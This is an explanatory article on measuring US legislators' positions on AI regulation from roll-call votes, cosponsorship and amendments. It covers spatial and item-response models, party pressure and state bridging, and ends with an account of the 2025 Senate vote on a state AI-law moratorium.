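# Measuring legislators' positions on AI regulation from votes, cosponsorship and amendments

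## What legislators put on record and what an ideal point is

Political scientists estimate where legislators stand on a subject from how they vote, which bills they introduce or cosponsor, and which amendments they offer. They usually express the estimate as an *ideal point*, a number on a scale that represents the policy a legislator would most like. Most of the data come from *roll-call votes*, in which each legislator's choice is recorded by name. Researchers have worked with these votes since at least 1902, largely because nobody can observe preferences directly and surveys of politicians are scarce. Clinton (2012) points out in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics* that even if there were more surveys, there would be reason to question who answers them and what the answers mean.

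AI regulation is a new and difficult subject for these methods. Members of the US Congress have introduced many AI bills but voted on few of them, and the bills cover topics as different as deepfake pornography and chip exports.

### The path of a bill

A federal bill normally becomes law when the House of Representatives (435 members) and the Senate (100) pass identical text and the President signs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's research staff, describes the usual stages but warns that many bills do not follow them in order.

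Only a member can introduce a bill. Other legislators can formally sign on to it as *cosponsors*. Sponsors often write to colleagues before introducing a bill and ask them to be original cosponsors, so that it starts with visible support. The public record then includes the bill's text, a date and a list of names, but not which members declined to sign or were never asked.

The bill next goes to a committee, and for most bills the record ends there. The committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing or a *markup*, the meeting at which members vote on changes and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The chair can set a bill aside without a vote. This power to keep a bill from reaching a vote is called *gatekeeping*. Its effect on AI legislation is visible in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of bills with their sponsors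 and status. On 3 August 2026, the parts on consumer protection and on AI developers listed 64 measures. Three had passed at least one chamber, and one of them, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual deepfakes, was law. Steptoe selects the bills it lists, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

When a committee marks up a bill, its report gives the recorded votes. These votes come from a small group of members and a filtered set of bills, since committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to approve the result. The chair can also substitute a new draft for the bill that members cosponsored.

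In the House, majority-party leaders choose what reaches the floor. Most bills reach it under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. For other bills, the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, sets terms that typically allow only a listed set of amendments or none. Amendments the committee excludes never get a floor vote. Members vote on the others by voice or by electronic device, and only electronic votes are recorded by name.

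The Senate works differently because any senator can prolong debate. It takes up a bill by unanimous consent, with no roll call, or by a vote on a motion to proceed. A senator can place a "hold" on a bill by warning the majority leader of an objection, and the leader might then not ask for consent. To end debate when some senators want to continue it, 16 senators sign a petition for *cloture*, and three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, must vote for it. After up to 30 more hours of consideration, the bill itself needs only a simple majority. A senator can therefore support cloture and oppose the bill, so treating the two votes as the same question will misplace that senator.

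The second chamber usually accepts the first chamber's text. If it does not, the two exchange amendments or appoint a conference committee, which works out a compromise partly in informal talks. Members then vote on the compromise but cannot amend it. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and a veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it. Because overrides are rare, negotiators usually accommodate the President's position beforehand, so some of the bargaining over a bill is finished before anyone votes.

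Much of the recent work on AI has happened in unrecorded talks of this kind. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. (*Preemption* is a federal rule that blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject.) In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. A draft has no cosponsors or votes, so even if journalists find out who asked for which clause, the official record will not show it.

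A bill's listed status can mislead. Steptoe lists the SAFE BOTs Act, on chatbots and minors, as "introduced", but its provisions were part of the KIDS Act, a larger package that the House passed on 29 June 2026.

### The spatial model of voting

To infer positions from votes, researchers need a theory of why a legislator votes yes. Nearly all use the spatial model. In the version that Poole (2005) sets out in *Spatial Models of Parliamentary Voting*, each legislator is one point and each roll call is two points, one for the policy that follows from a yes and one for the policy that follows from a no. The legislator is more likely to vote for the nearer policy.

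Take a line on which 0 means no rules for AI developers and 1 means the strictest regime anyone in the chamber wants. The *status quo*, the policy that stays in force if a proposal fails, is 0. A bill would move policy to 0.6. A legislator with ideal point x votes yes if

|x − 0.6| < |x − 0|

which holds whenever x is above 0.3. That halfway mark is the *cutpoint*, the place on the scale that separates those expected to vote yes from those expected to vote no. A legislator at 0.25 is 0.25 from the status quo and 0.35 from the bill, and votes no, despite wanting some regulation. A legislator at 0.4 votes yes although the bill goes further than she would like. One at 1.0 also votes yes, and finds the bill feeble. From this single roll call an analyst learns only which side of 0.3 each member is on; placing them more finely takes many votes with different cutpoints, and a statistical model to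 combine them.

The halfway rule assumes that legislators care only about how far an option is from their ideal point, not in which direction. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, calls such preferences *Euclidean*. They are stricter than *single-peaked* preferences, where a voter likes options less the further they lie from the ideal point in either direction, but may dislike one direction more than the other. Only Euclidean preferences put the cutpoint at the midpoint for everyone. A legislator at 0.35 who minds overregulation more than underregulation could reasonably vote against the bill at 0.6, and the model would place her below 0.3.

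A legislator's vote also depends on what she thinks will happen if the bill fails. Clinton and Meirowitz (2001) describe the choice as a comparison between the world if the proposal passes and the world if it fails. For AI, the world without a federal bill keeps changing, because states pass laws while Congress deliberates. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act as enacted. If laws like these raise the effective status quo from 0 to 0.4, the cutpoint for the same federal bill at 0.6 moves to 0.5. The legislator at 0.4, who would have voted yes a year earlier, now votes no even though her views have not changed.

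### The median legislator

The best-known result of the spatial model is Duncan Black's 1948 proof that, under certain conditions, the median voter's ideal point beats any other option in a majority vote between the two. The median voter is the one with as many colleagues to the left as to the right.

Suppose five legislators have ideal points of 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The bill at 0.6 beats the status quo of 0 by three votes to two. But an amendment that cuts the bill back to 0.4, the median, beats 0.6 by three to two, since the cutpoint between them is 0.5. No other policy beats 0.4, because the median legislator and the two below her prefer it to any stricter policy, and she and the two above her prefer it to any laxer one.

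The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the formal conditions for the median voter theorem: the options lie along one line, every voter's preferences are single-peaked on it, and the number of voters is odd. To predict an actual outcome, one must also assume that everybody votes for the option they prefer, that a simple majority decides, and that somebody is free to propose the median policy. Committee chairs and House leaders can keep that proposal off the floor, and in the Senate a simple majority is often not enough.

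Miller shows that under a higher threshold, two *pivots* replace the single median voter, and a new policy wins only if both prefer it. If the five legislators above needed four votes, the pivots would be the members at 0.25 and 0.7. The bill at 0.6 would fail, because the member at 0.25 is closer to 0. A bill at 0.45 would pass by four to one. With 100 senators and a threshold of 60, the pivots are the 41st and 60th senators counted from either end, and no proposal can defeat a status quo that lies between them. A majority of senators may therefore sincerely want stricter AI rules and still lose.

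The result becomes even less reliable when legislators disagree on more than one dimension. If they care both about how strict the rules are and about whether Washington or the states should write them, different majorities will want different changes to the same bill, and every policy may lose to some alternative. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives a weaker result: under certain conditions on how voters' preferences vary, the average voter's favourite policy cannot be beaten if a change requires a 64% majority. Miller thinks the common description of majority rule in several dimensions as "chaotic" may be exaggerated.

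### Preference, public position and vote

A legislator's preference, public position and vote can differ. Her *preference* is the policy she would enact if it were up to her. Her *public position* is what she tells voters, donors and colleagues she supports. Her *vote* is a choice between two options on a particular day. In the example so far, her vote followed directly from her preference.

Clinton acknowledges that the literature has not settled whether an ideal point measures a legislator's preferences over outcomes or the position the legislator takes in public. It may reflect personal conviction, the wishes of constituents or some mixture. A public position is enough for studying how well members represent their districts, but studying which policies a chamber will enact requires preferences over outcomes. Researchers who treat a public position as a preference over outcomes cannot detect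 the mistake from the estimates alone.

If party leaders or donors shift a legislator's votes by an amount p from her true ideal point x, the analyst recovers x* = x + p. If a member's ideal point is 0.2 and party leaders push her up by 0.15, she votes as if it were 0.35. She then votes yes on the bill at 0.6 and looks like a moderate supporter of regulation. The pressure probably differs from member to member and from vote to vote, and the analyst cannot tell from the votes alone whether there was any.

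Members also vote strategically, choosing an option for its effect on the final outcome rather than because they prefer it. Clinton cites work on Senate majority leaders, who sometimes vote with the other side for a procedural advantage when their own side is losing, and who therefore look more extreme or more moderate than they are. If every legislator voted strategically, the estimates would consistently reflect preferences over expected outcomes. When only some do, the estimates mix those preferences with preferences over the options being voted on. The standard methods also assume that missing a vote is unrelated to the issue or the legislator's views, but a member who doesn't want to take a public position on an AI bill has an obvious reason to miss the vote.

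### What "AI regulation" covers

Counts of AI bills vary widely because people define an AI bill differently. In *The State of State AI* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum counted 210 bills in 42 states in the 2025 sessions that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and noted that other trackers had found more than 1,000. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, put the number for 2026 at more than 1,500 in 45 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). It also found that legislators were moving from broad frameworks to narrow rules on particular products, especially chatbots. Researchers at Brown University use 159 questions to code the contents of a single AI bill.

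At the federal level, "AI regulation" covers at least seven subjects. The examples on preemption come from Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) and Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026), and the others are in Steptoe's federal tracker.

| Subject | Example | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | A federal framework that overrides state AI laws; a House bill against such a moratorium | President Trump for; Beyer, Matsui, Lieu and other House Democrats against |
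| Consumer protection | AI LEAD Act: liability for harm that AI systems cause | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) |
| Safety of the most capable models | FRONTIER Act: audits, incident reports, power to suspend a dangerous model | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) |
| Deepfakes | TAKE IT DOWN Act: platforms must remove sexual images published without consent | Salazar (R), Cruz (R) |
| Child safety | GUARD Act: age checks for chatbots | Moore (R), Foushee (D), Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) |
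| Data centres | A moratorium on building them | Ocasio-Cortez (D), Sanders (I) |
| Chip exports | GAIN AI Act: American buyers come before buyers in countries of concern | Moolenaar (R), Banks (R) |

One number may not be enough to describe a legislator's position on AI regulation, as Senator Ted Cruz's record shows. He sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act and a bill that requires family accounts before children can use chatbots. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, he has also pledged to bring back a moratorium on state AI laws and has proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let the government suspend federal rules that AI companies identify as obstacles. Averaging these positions on a scale from less regulation to more would place Cruz near the middle. A senator who wanted mild rules on everything would also land there, but the two would vote differently on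 most of the bills in the table.

Some AI issues also involve older disputes. A vote to restrict chip exports may reflect a member's attitude to China more than their attitude to AI companies, and the politics of data centres is partly about household electricity bills. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) describes an Oklahoma law that makes data centres and other very large customers pay the costs utilities incur to serve them.

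A single bill can also combine several subjects. The FRONTIER Act would place new federal duties on the developers of the most capable models and stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency. A member could vote for it to get strict national rules or to get rid of stricter ones in New York, and the roll call would record the same yes. Such votes may still line up with the left-right scale, but that has to be tested with data, and the result depends on how researchers estimate the scale.

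## Estimating positions from roll-call votes

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each legislator and a column for each roll call. Suppose the five legislators from the earlier example, with ideal points of 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, vote on four AI bills with cutpoints of 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. If each of them always votes for the nearer policy, the table looks like this:

| Legislator | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 | Bill 4 |
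|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | no |
| B | yes | no | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | no |
| D | yes | yes | yes | no |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An analyst who has only the table can recover the legislators' order, because A to E and its reverse are the only orders in which one cutpoint per bill separates every yes from every no. The distances between legislators are harder to recover, because the table would be the same whether B was at 0.16 or 0.29.

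In real roll-call data, legislators sometimes break the pattern, and how often they do so helps show how far they are from a cutpoint. A member who votes yes on 95% of the bills with cutpoints near 0.3 is probably well above 0.3, and one who votes yes on 55% of them is probably close to it. To turn these frequencies into distances, the analyst needs a model of how the probability of a yes vote depends on a legislator's position.

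### The item-response model

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, assume that a legislator's dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from her ideal point. A random term stands for everything else that affects her vote. For a bill at 0.6 and a status quo of 0, the net appeal of a yes to a legislator at x is

x² − (x − 0.6)² = 1.2(x − 0.3)

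plus the random term. The expression is zero at the midpoint, 0.3, which is the cutpoint from the spatial model. Under one common assumption about the random term, the chance of a yes is then a logistic function:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − c)))

Here x is the ideal point, c is the cutpoint and β is the *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the vote separates legislators on either side of the cutpoint. With a discrimination of 10, legislators at 0.25, 0.4 and 1.0 vote yes with probabilities of 38%, 73% and 99.9%. With a discrimination of 2, the probabilities are 48%, 55% and 80%, and the vote is a much weaker guide to who stands where. (Clinton and colleagues mostly use a normal curve in place of the logistic one, which has a very similar shape.)

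Discrimination depends on the distance between the two policies and on the amount of noise. A bill has low discrimination if it would barely change the status quo or if members support it for unrelated reasons. The latter could easily be true of the FRONTIER Act, which mixes new federal duties with preemption. Discrimination is negative if a yes vote moves policy toward the lower end of the scale. On a scale from less regulation to more, a vote for a moratorium on state AI laws would do this.

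Political scientists took the name *item-response model* from educational testers, who use the same equation. In a test, x is a student's ability, each item is a question, and c reflects how hard the question is. Testers rarely want a question that weaker students answer correctly more often than stronger ones. Roll calls have no correct answer, so the probability of a yea vote might rise with a legislator's x on about half of them and fall on the rest.

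### How the computer finds the positions

The analyst observes only the votes and has to estimate everything on the right-hand side of the equation. For the US Senate of 1997–98, Clinton and colleagues had 100 senators and 534 roll calls that were not unanimous. They had to estimate one ideal point per senator and two numbers per roll call, for a total of 1,168 unknowns.

What makes the problem manageable is that each half of it is easy once the other half is known. If the analyst knew every cutpoint and discrimination, finding a senator's ideal point would be an ordinary regression on her votes. If the ideal points were known, so would finding the cutpoints. The procedure therefore alternates:

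1. Start with rough ideal points, based on which legislators tend to vote together.
2. Treat these as correct and estimate the cutpoint and discrimination of each roll call.
3. Treat the roll-call estimates as correct and re-estimate each ideal point, giving more weight to votes with higher discrimination.
4. Repeat until the results settle.

Clinton and colleagues use a Bayesian version. They begin with a *prior*, a deliberately vague distribution of where each unknown might be. In each round, they draw a random value for each unknown from the range that the votes and the prior allow. They typically run between 50,000 and 500,000 rounds and keep the draws from a few hundred widely spaced ones. The average of a senator's kept draws is her estimated ideal point, and their spread measures the uncertainty of that estimate.

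The draws can also be used to calculate the probability that a senator holds a given rank, which matters for the pivots discussed earlier. In the Senate of 1999–2000, Susan Collins was the 50th senator from the left in 98% of the draws. The identity of the 60th senator, whose vote can decide whether cloture succeeds, was much less certain. Thirteen Republicans were possible, and the most likely, Ted Stevens, had a probability of only 41%. Yet the 60th senator's position on the scale could be estimated fairly precisely, because several senators were bunched around it. A lobbyist might therefore know how far to soften a bill without knowing whose vote the change would win.

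Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the older method, NOMINATE, in the early 1980s. It also alternates between legislators and roll calls, but searches for the single set of values that makes the observed votes most probable. Researchers usually apply the W-NOMINATE version to one Congress at a time. DW-NOMINATE connects different Congresses and produces the widely used scores on the Voteview website.

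NOMINATE also assumes that legislators have bell-shaped preferences, so policies very far from a legislator's position all seem about equally bad to that legislator. Suppose the status quo is at 0, a bill is at 1, and three legislators are at 1, 3 and 5, with the width of the bell curve as the unit. Under squared distance, the net appeal of voting yes rises from 1 to 5 to 9 across the three legislators. Under the bell curve, it falls from 0.39 to 0.12 to almost nothing, so the legislator at 5 is nearly indifferent.

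The choice of method makes little difference in a large chamber. Clinton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between their Bayesian estimates and those of W-NOMINATE for the House of 1999–2000. The estimates differed mainly at the Democratic extreme. W-NOMINATE discards very lopsided roll calls and used 871, while the Bayesian model used all 1,073 that were not unanimous and could separate the most liberal members from one another. This agreement depends on many members, many votes and one dominant dimension. With a dozen votes on AI, the prior and the assumed shape of preferences would affect the result much more.

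Both methods can use more than one dimension, and *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) lets a legislator's position vary with the subject of the vote.

### Why the analyst must fix the scale

The votes alone cannot determine the numbers on the scale. If a legislator is at 1 and a bill has a cutpoint of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, then β(x − c) is 1 and the chance of a yes is 73%. Both values stay the same if the analyst doubles both positions and halves the discrimination, adds 10 to both positions, or reverses every sign. The same holds for every legislator and every bill, so no number of votes could show which version is right. Statisticians call this a failure of *identification*.

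The analyst has to set the scale by assumption. One option that Clinton and colleagues use is to fix the positions of two well-known senators, with the liberal Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1. Another is to require that the ideal points average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The second option sets the origin and the unit but not the direction, so the analyst also needs a rule such as giving a prominent conservative a positive score. In two dimensions, the analyst has to fix the positions of three legislators.

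If the scores average 0, a legislator who scores 0 is average for her chamber. She isn't necessarily neutral about regulation, because the average member might want strict rules. A score of 0.8 also doesn't mean twice as much support as a score of 0.4.

Changes over time are also ambiguous. Clinton and colleagues compared senators before and after May 2001, when James Jeffords left the Republican Party and gave Democrats control of the Senate. They could measure only how senators had moved relative to one another, because the votes would have looked the same whether every senator had moved to the right by the same amount or the proposals had moved to the left. Similarly, if all members of Congress became more favourable to AI rules while the bills became stricter, the two changes could cancel out and leave the scores unchanged.

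### How well the model fits

Analysts usually report the share of votes that a model *classifies correctly*. A vote counts as correct if the model gave the legislator's actual choice a probability above 50%. Clinton and colleagues' one-dimensional model correctly classified 89.9% of the 444,326 individual votes cast in the House in 1999–2000.

The share of votes predicted correctly is hard to judge without knowing how close the roll calls were. In July 2025, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Someone who predicted that every senator would vote with the majority would be right about 99% of them without knowing anything about any senator.

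*Proportional reduction in error* corrects for this by comparing the model with that simple guess:

PRE = (votes on the smaller side − model's errors) / votes on the smaller side

The proportional reduction in error is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than guessing that every legislator votes with the majority. Suppose a model makes 4 errors on a 95–5 vote and 10 on a 52–48 vote. The guess would make 5 errors on the first and 48 on the second, so the reduction in error is 0.20 for the lopsided vote and 0.79 for the close one, even though the model classifies 96% of the first vote correctly and only 90% of the second. To combine the two votes, the analyst subtracts the model's total errors (14) from the guess's total errors (53) and divides the result by 53, which gives 0.74.

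Lopsided votes tend to make a model look better than it is, even though they are the votes it explains least. In the House data, 66 of the 1,073 roll calls had no clear relation to the left-right scale, and all but two of these had margins of 60–40 or wider.

A high reduction in error does not show why members voted as they did. On a perfect party-line vote, any scale that puts all Democrats to the left of all Republicans makes no errors, whether members voted from conviction or because their leaders told them to.

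### How much one vote reveals

The same equation shows how much each vote narrows the range of possible ideal points. *Precision* is one divided by the square of the standard deviation, which measures uncertainty about the ideal point. In the logistic model, a vote adds approximately β²p(1 − p) to the precision, where β is the vote's discrimination and p is the legislator's chance of voting yes. When β is 2, this is 4p(1 − p).

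If an analyst knows only that positions in the chamber follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the precision of a legislator's estimated position is 1. Five votes on which she was equally likely to vote yes or no each add 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which raises the precision to 6 and lowers the standard deviation to 1/√6, or about 0.41. If she was instead 99% likely to vote yes each time, each vote adds only about 0.04, so the five votes raise the precision to about 1.2 and lower the standard deviation only to about 0.91. It would take about 126 such votes to add as much precision as the five even ones.

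How much a vote reveals about a legislator depends on that legislator's probability of voting yes, which can be very different from the split in the chamber. With a discrimination of 2, a member who is 2.3 units above the cutpoint votes yes 99% of the time, even if the chamber divides 50–50. Close votes therefore reveal little about members at the extremes, and Clinton and colleagues found that their estimate of the position of Paul Wellstone, one of the most liberal senators, was quite imprecise. Lopsided votes can be informative about such members if the cutpoint falls among them, which is why keeping these votes helped to separate the most liberal Democrats in the House.

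Even five ideal votes would leave a standard deviation of 0.41, so the 95% interval for a senator estimated at 0 would run from about −0.8 to 0.8. If senators' positions are normally distributed, she could rank anywhere from about 21st to 79th, and the votes would not show whether she is the pivot on an AI bill. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take 99 such votes.

These calculations also treat the cutpoints and discriminations as known, but the analyst estimates them from the same votes, which adds uncertainty. W-NOMINATE's usual standard errors leave out this added uncertainty, as Poole and Rosenthal acknowledged. One remedy is to simulate many new tables of votes from the fitted model, re-estimate the positions from each, and measure how much they vary. Statisticians are still looking for quicker ways to measure the uncertainty, for example in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point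 Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026).

### Party pressure

The standard model assumes that once a legislator's ideal point is known, her colleagues' votes don't help predict her own. Party pressure violates this assumption and shifts the estimated ideal points, making the parties look further apart than they are.

One way to allow for party pressure is to add a term δ to β(x − c) for Democrats only, with a separate value for each roll call. This gives each party its own cutpoint. With a discrimination of 2 and a δ of 2, the Democrats' cutpoint is one unit lower than the Republicans', and a Democrat and a Republican with the same ideal point can be expected to vote differently. But if every vote might involve pressure, the analyst cannot tell a disciplined party from a like-minded one, so she needs some votes that she can assume were free of pressure.

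Snyder and Groseclose (2000), in *Estimating party influence in congressional roll-call voting*, estimated ideal points from lopsided roll calls, on which more than 65% of members voted the same way, because leaders have little reason to pressure members when the outcome is certain. They then tested whether party still helped to predict votes on closer roll calls, and found that it usually did. In the working-paper version, Snyder and Groseclose (1997) found strong evidence of party pressure in both chambers in almost every Congress from 1871 to 1995. In the House after the Second World War, they found it especially often on procedural votes, such as those on the rule for debating a bill.

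McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001), in *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*, objected that the method exaggerates the influence of party. Lopsided votes have cutpoints near the extremes, so they separate moderates poorly. If the first step blurs the difference between a moderate Democrat and a moderate Republican, party membership will predict their votes in the second step simply because it carries the lost information. In *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach*, an appendix to their article, they generated artificial votes without party pressure and argued from the results that the method is likely to detect pressure anyway.

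McCarty and colleagues also tried separate cutpoints for each party on House votes from 1947 to 1998, which improved the fit marginally at best. But members who switched parties changed their ideal points, which suggests that party discipline affects a member's whole record rather than particular votes.

Snyder and Groseclose (2001) replied in *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting* that their estimates for moderates were about as accurate as those for extremists. Voting is partly random, so moderates often side with the extremists on lopsided votes. Their data also included roll calls that needed a supermajority, where even a 50–50 split is a clear defeat. They added that classification success is a poor test of party pressure, which seems right. If leaders raise a member's chance of voting yes from 60% to 90%, the pressure is substantial, but the model predicts a yes either way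 and its score doesn't change.

Cox and Poole (2002), in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, considered the Snyder-Groseclose method biased toward finding party effects and thought McCarty and colleagues had misread their own tests. They instead compared how united each party was on a roll call with how united it should have been if party pressure were constant, and also found party influence in the House.

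Clinton and colleagues estimated ideal points and party effects together, using all 534 of the 1997–98 Senate votes. They assumed that party had no effect on the 257 lopsided votes. Of the 277 close votes, 93 showed a clear party effect. Even the smallest of these effects would give a Democrat with no preference either way a 73% chance of voting yes, and a Republican with no preference a 27% chance. In the standard model, the two parties' ideal points did not overlap. With party effects included, the most conservative Democrat, John Breaux, was level with the most liberal Republicans. Clinton and colleagues call these effects "party-specific inducements" because lobbying aimed at one party would look the same.

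The evidence that party affects votes is strong, and the dispute is mostly about how much of that effect reflects party pressure and how much reflects members' own positions. Canen, Kendall and Trebbi later found, in *Political Parties as Drivers of US Polarization, 1927-2018*, that leaving out party discipline distorts explanations of polarization. A standard score may therefore predict a member's votes on AI bills well while her party's demands stay the same, but it is a poor guide when party leaders change their position or let members vote as they like.

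The Jeffords case shows how strongly a member's role can affect the estimate. His ideal point moved to the left when he quit the Republican Party, but the new majority leader, Tom Daschle, moved further. Daschle went from about the 10th senator from the left to the 41st, while Trent Lott, who lost the post, went from about the 77th to the 97th. Clinton and colleagues suggest that majority leaders moderate their positions, but the procedural votes that leaders cast with the other side, described earlier, could produce much the same pattern.

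### When both extremes vote no

In the standard item-response model, the probability of a yes vote on a given bill either always rises or always falls along the scale. A member who wants the strictest AI rules should therefore be the most likely to vote for a modest bill. In practice, she might vote against it because it is too weak, alongside colleagues who oppose any regulation. If she does this often, the model places her closer to those colleagues, making her look like a moderate.

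Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, show how large the error can be. NOMINATE ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of House Democrats in 2019–20 because of a fairly small number of votes against her party from the left. In November 2021, for example, she and five other progressives voted with conservative Republicans against an infrastructure bill, to keep up pressure for a larger social spending package.

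Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, deal with the problem by using an *unfolding model*, in which the chance of a yes vote is highest at some point on the scale and falls off on both sides. The model begins with four hypothetical responses: no from below, yes from below, yes from above and no from above. Since the voting record does not distinguish a no from below from a no from above, the model adds their probabilities together, and does the same for the two kinds of yes. With a discrimination of 2 and a typical width, a legislator votes yes 88% of the time at the peak, 53% one unit away in either direction, and 12% two units away.

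If the peak lies far out at one end of the scale, almost all legislators are on the same side of it and the curve looks like the ordinary one. The method can therefore handle both kinds of vote, but it has to estimate one extra number per roll call. In simulations without ends-against-the-middle voting, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery got nearly the same estimates as the standard model, and their model fitted the House votes of 2019–20 better. However, a no vote is now ambiguous, so a legislator's votes may be compatible with two very different positions. The computer has to search more widely, and the analyst needs enough other votes to tell which extreme the legislator belongs to. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) develops further models of this type.

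There is also a theoretical problem, because the spatial model assumes that members compare a bill only with the status quo. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery conclude that some members don't make that comparison, or also consider other things. These members may be thinking of a stronger bill next year or of how a compromise will look to their supporters.

Seo and colleagues keep the ordinary curve and look for individual votes that don't fit it. Their model can add a correction to any single vote, but each correction carries a fixed penalty, so the model adds one only where a vote is very surprising given the rest of the member's record. On the votes of 2019–20, this moved Ocasio-Cortez from about the 48th percentile of the House, counted from the left, to the 3rd, and Thomas Massie, a libertarian Republican, from the 76th to the 99th.

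Seo and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data, by reversing 80 of 1,455 votes for each of four liberal Democrats. The standard estimates moved toward the centre by more than 0.6, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1, while the corrected estimates stayed within 0.2 of the truth. So few votes had such a large effect because the researchers reversed votes with high discrimination, which count most in the estimate. But they created the artificial protests in exactly the form that their method looks for. With real votes, the method can only show that a vote was unusual. A member who sincerely disagrees with her party about AI would also cast unusual votes, and the correction might remove the evidence that a study of AI regulation needs.

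### Putting state legislators on one scale

State legislatures have produced much of the law on AI, but a senator in Colorado and one in Texas never vote on the same bill. Since each chamber's scale has its own arbitrary origin and unit, a score of 0.5 in one state can't be compared with 0.5 in another. To connect the scales, researchers need a *bridge*, meaning people who have served in both chambers or questions that members of both have answered.

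Shor, Berry and McCarty, in *A Bridge to Somewhere*, used state legislators who later went to Congress to place state and federal legislators on a common scale. This works if those who move keep roughly the same views, but only some legislators move, and they may not be typical of their states. Shor and McCarty (2011), in *The Ideological Mapping of American Legislatures*, linked more legislators by using a questionnaire that the nonprofit Project Vote Smart regularly sent to state and congressional candidates in every state.

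The researchers first estimate ideal points from roll calls within each state. They then estimate a second set of positions from the questionnaire, whose common questions put all respondents on one scale. They use the legislators who appear in both sets to convert roll-call scores to the questionnaire scale. Suppose that in one state, members with roll-call scores of −1 and +1 have questionnaire scores of −0.2 and 0.6. The conversion is then 0.2 + 0.4 × (roll-call score), so a colleague who never returned the questionnaire but has a roll-call score of 0.5 gets a score of 0.4 on the questionnaire scale. With many respondents, the researchers fit a line to all their pairs of scores.

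The conversion assumes that candidates answer the questionnaire in line with how they later vote, and that those who ignore it are similar to those who respond. If party pressure is strong in one legislature and weak in another, candidates who gave the same answers could vote quite differently once in office.

*Two Decades of Polarization in American State Legislatures* extends the scores to all fifty states from 1996 to 2020. Researchers can use them to check whether the sponsors of AI bills in different states come from the same part of the left-right scale. The scores do not measure how much AI regulation a legislator wants, because both the roll calls and the questionnaire cover politics in general. A common scale for AI would need its own way to link legislators across states, such as identical AI questions put to legislators in many states.

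## What a recorded vote on AI reveals

The estimation methods treat a vote as evidence of what a legislator prefers, but votes on AI are often poor evidence. On 1 July 2025, for example, 99 of 100 senators voted to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, including Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the moratorium.

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

The moratorium came from the House, which passed it early on 22 May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of Republican measures on taxes, spending and immigration. Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025), in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, reported that the moratorium would stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The bill passed by 215 to 214, with one member voting present (House Republican Cloakroom, *Wednesday May 21st 2025*, 2025).

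Senate Republicans took up the package under *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets them pass budget measures by a simple majority. To fit the procedure's rules, Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, revised the moratorium so that states that regulated AI would lose access to certain federal funds. Accounts differed on how much money this affected. Insurance Journal described the Senate text as affecting only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, while Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it put $42 billion in broadband grants at risk.

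Many Republicans outside Congress opposed the plan. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, reports that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had planned an amendment to strike the moratorium. On 30 June, Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported that she had dropped it in return for a weaker moratorium. This version would last five years and let states keep laws that protect children online or people's names, images and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*,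 called this condition a loophole that would still leave many child-safety laws subject to the moratorium.

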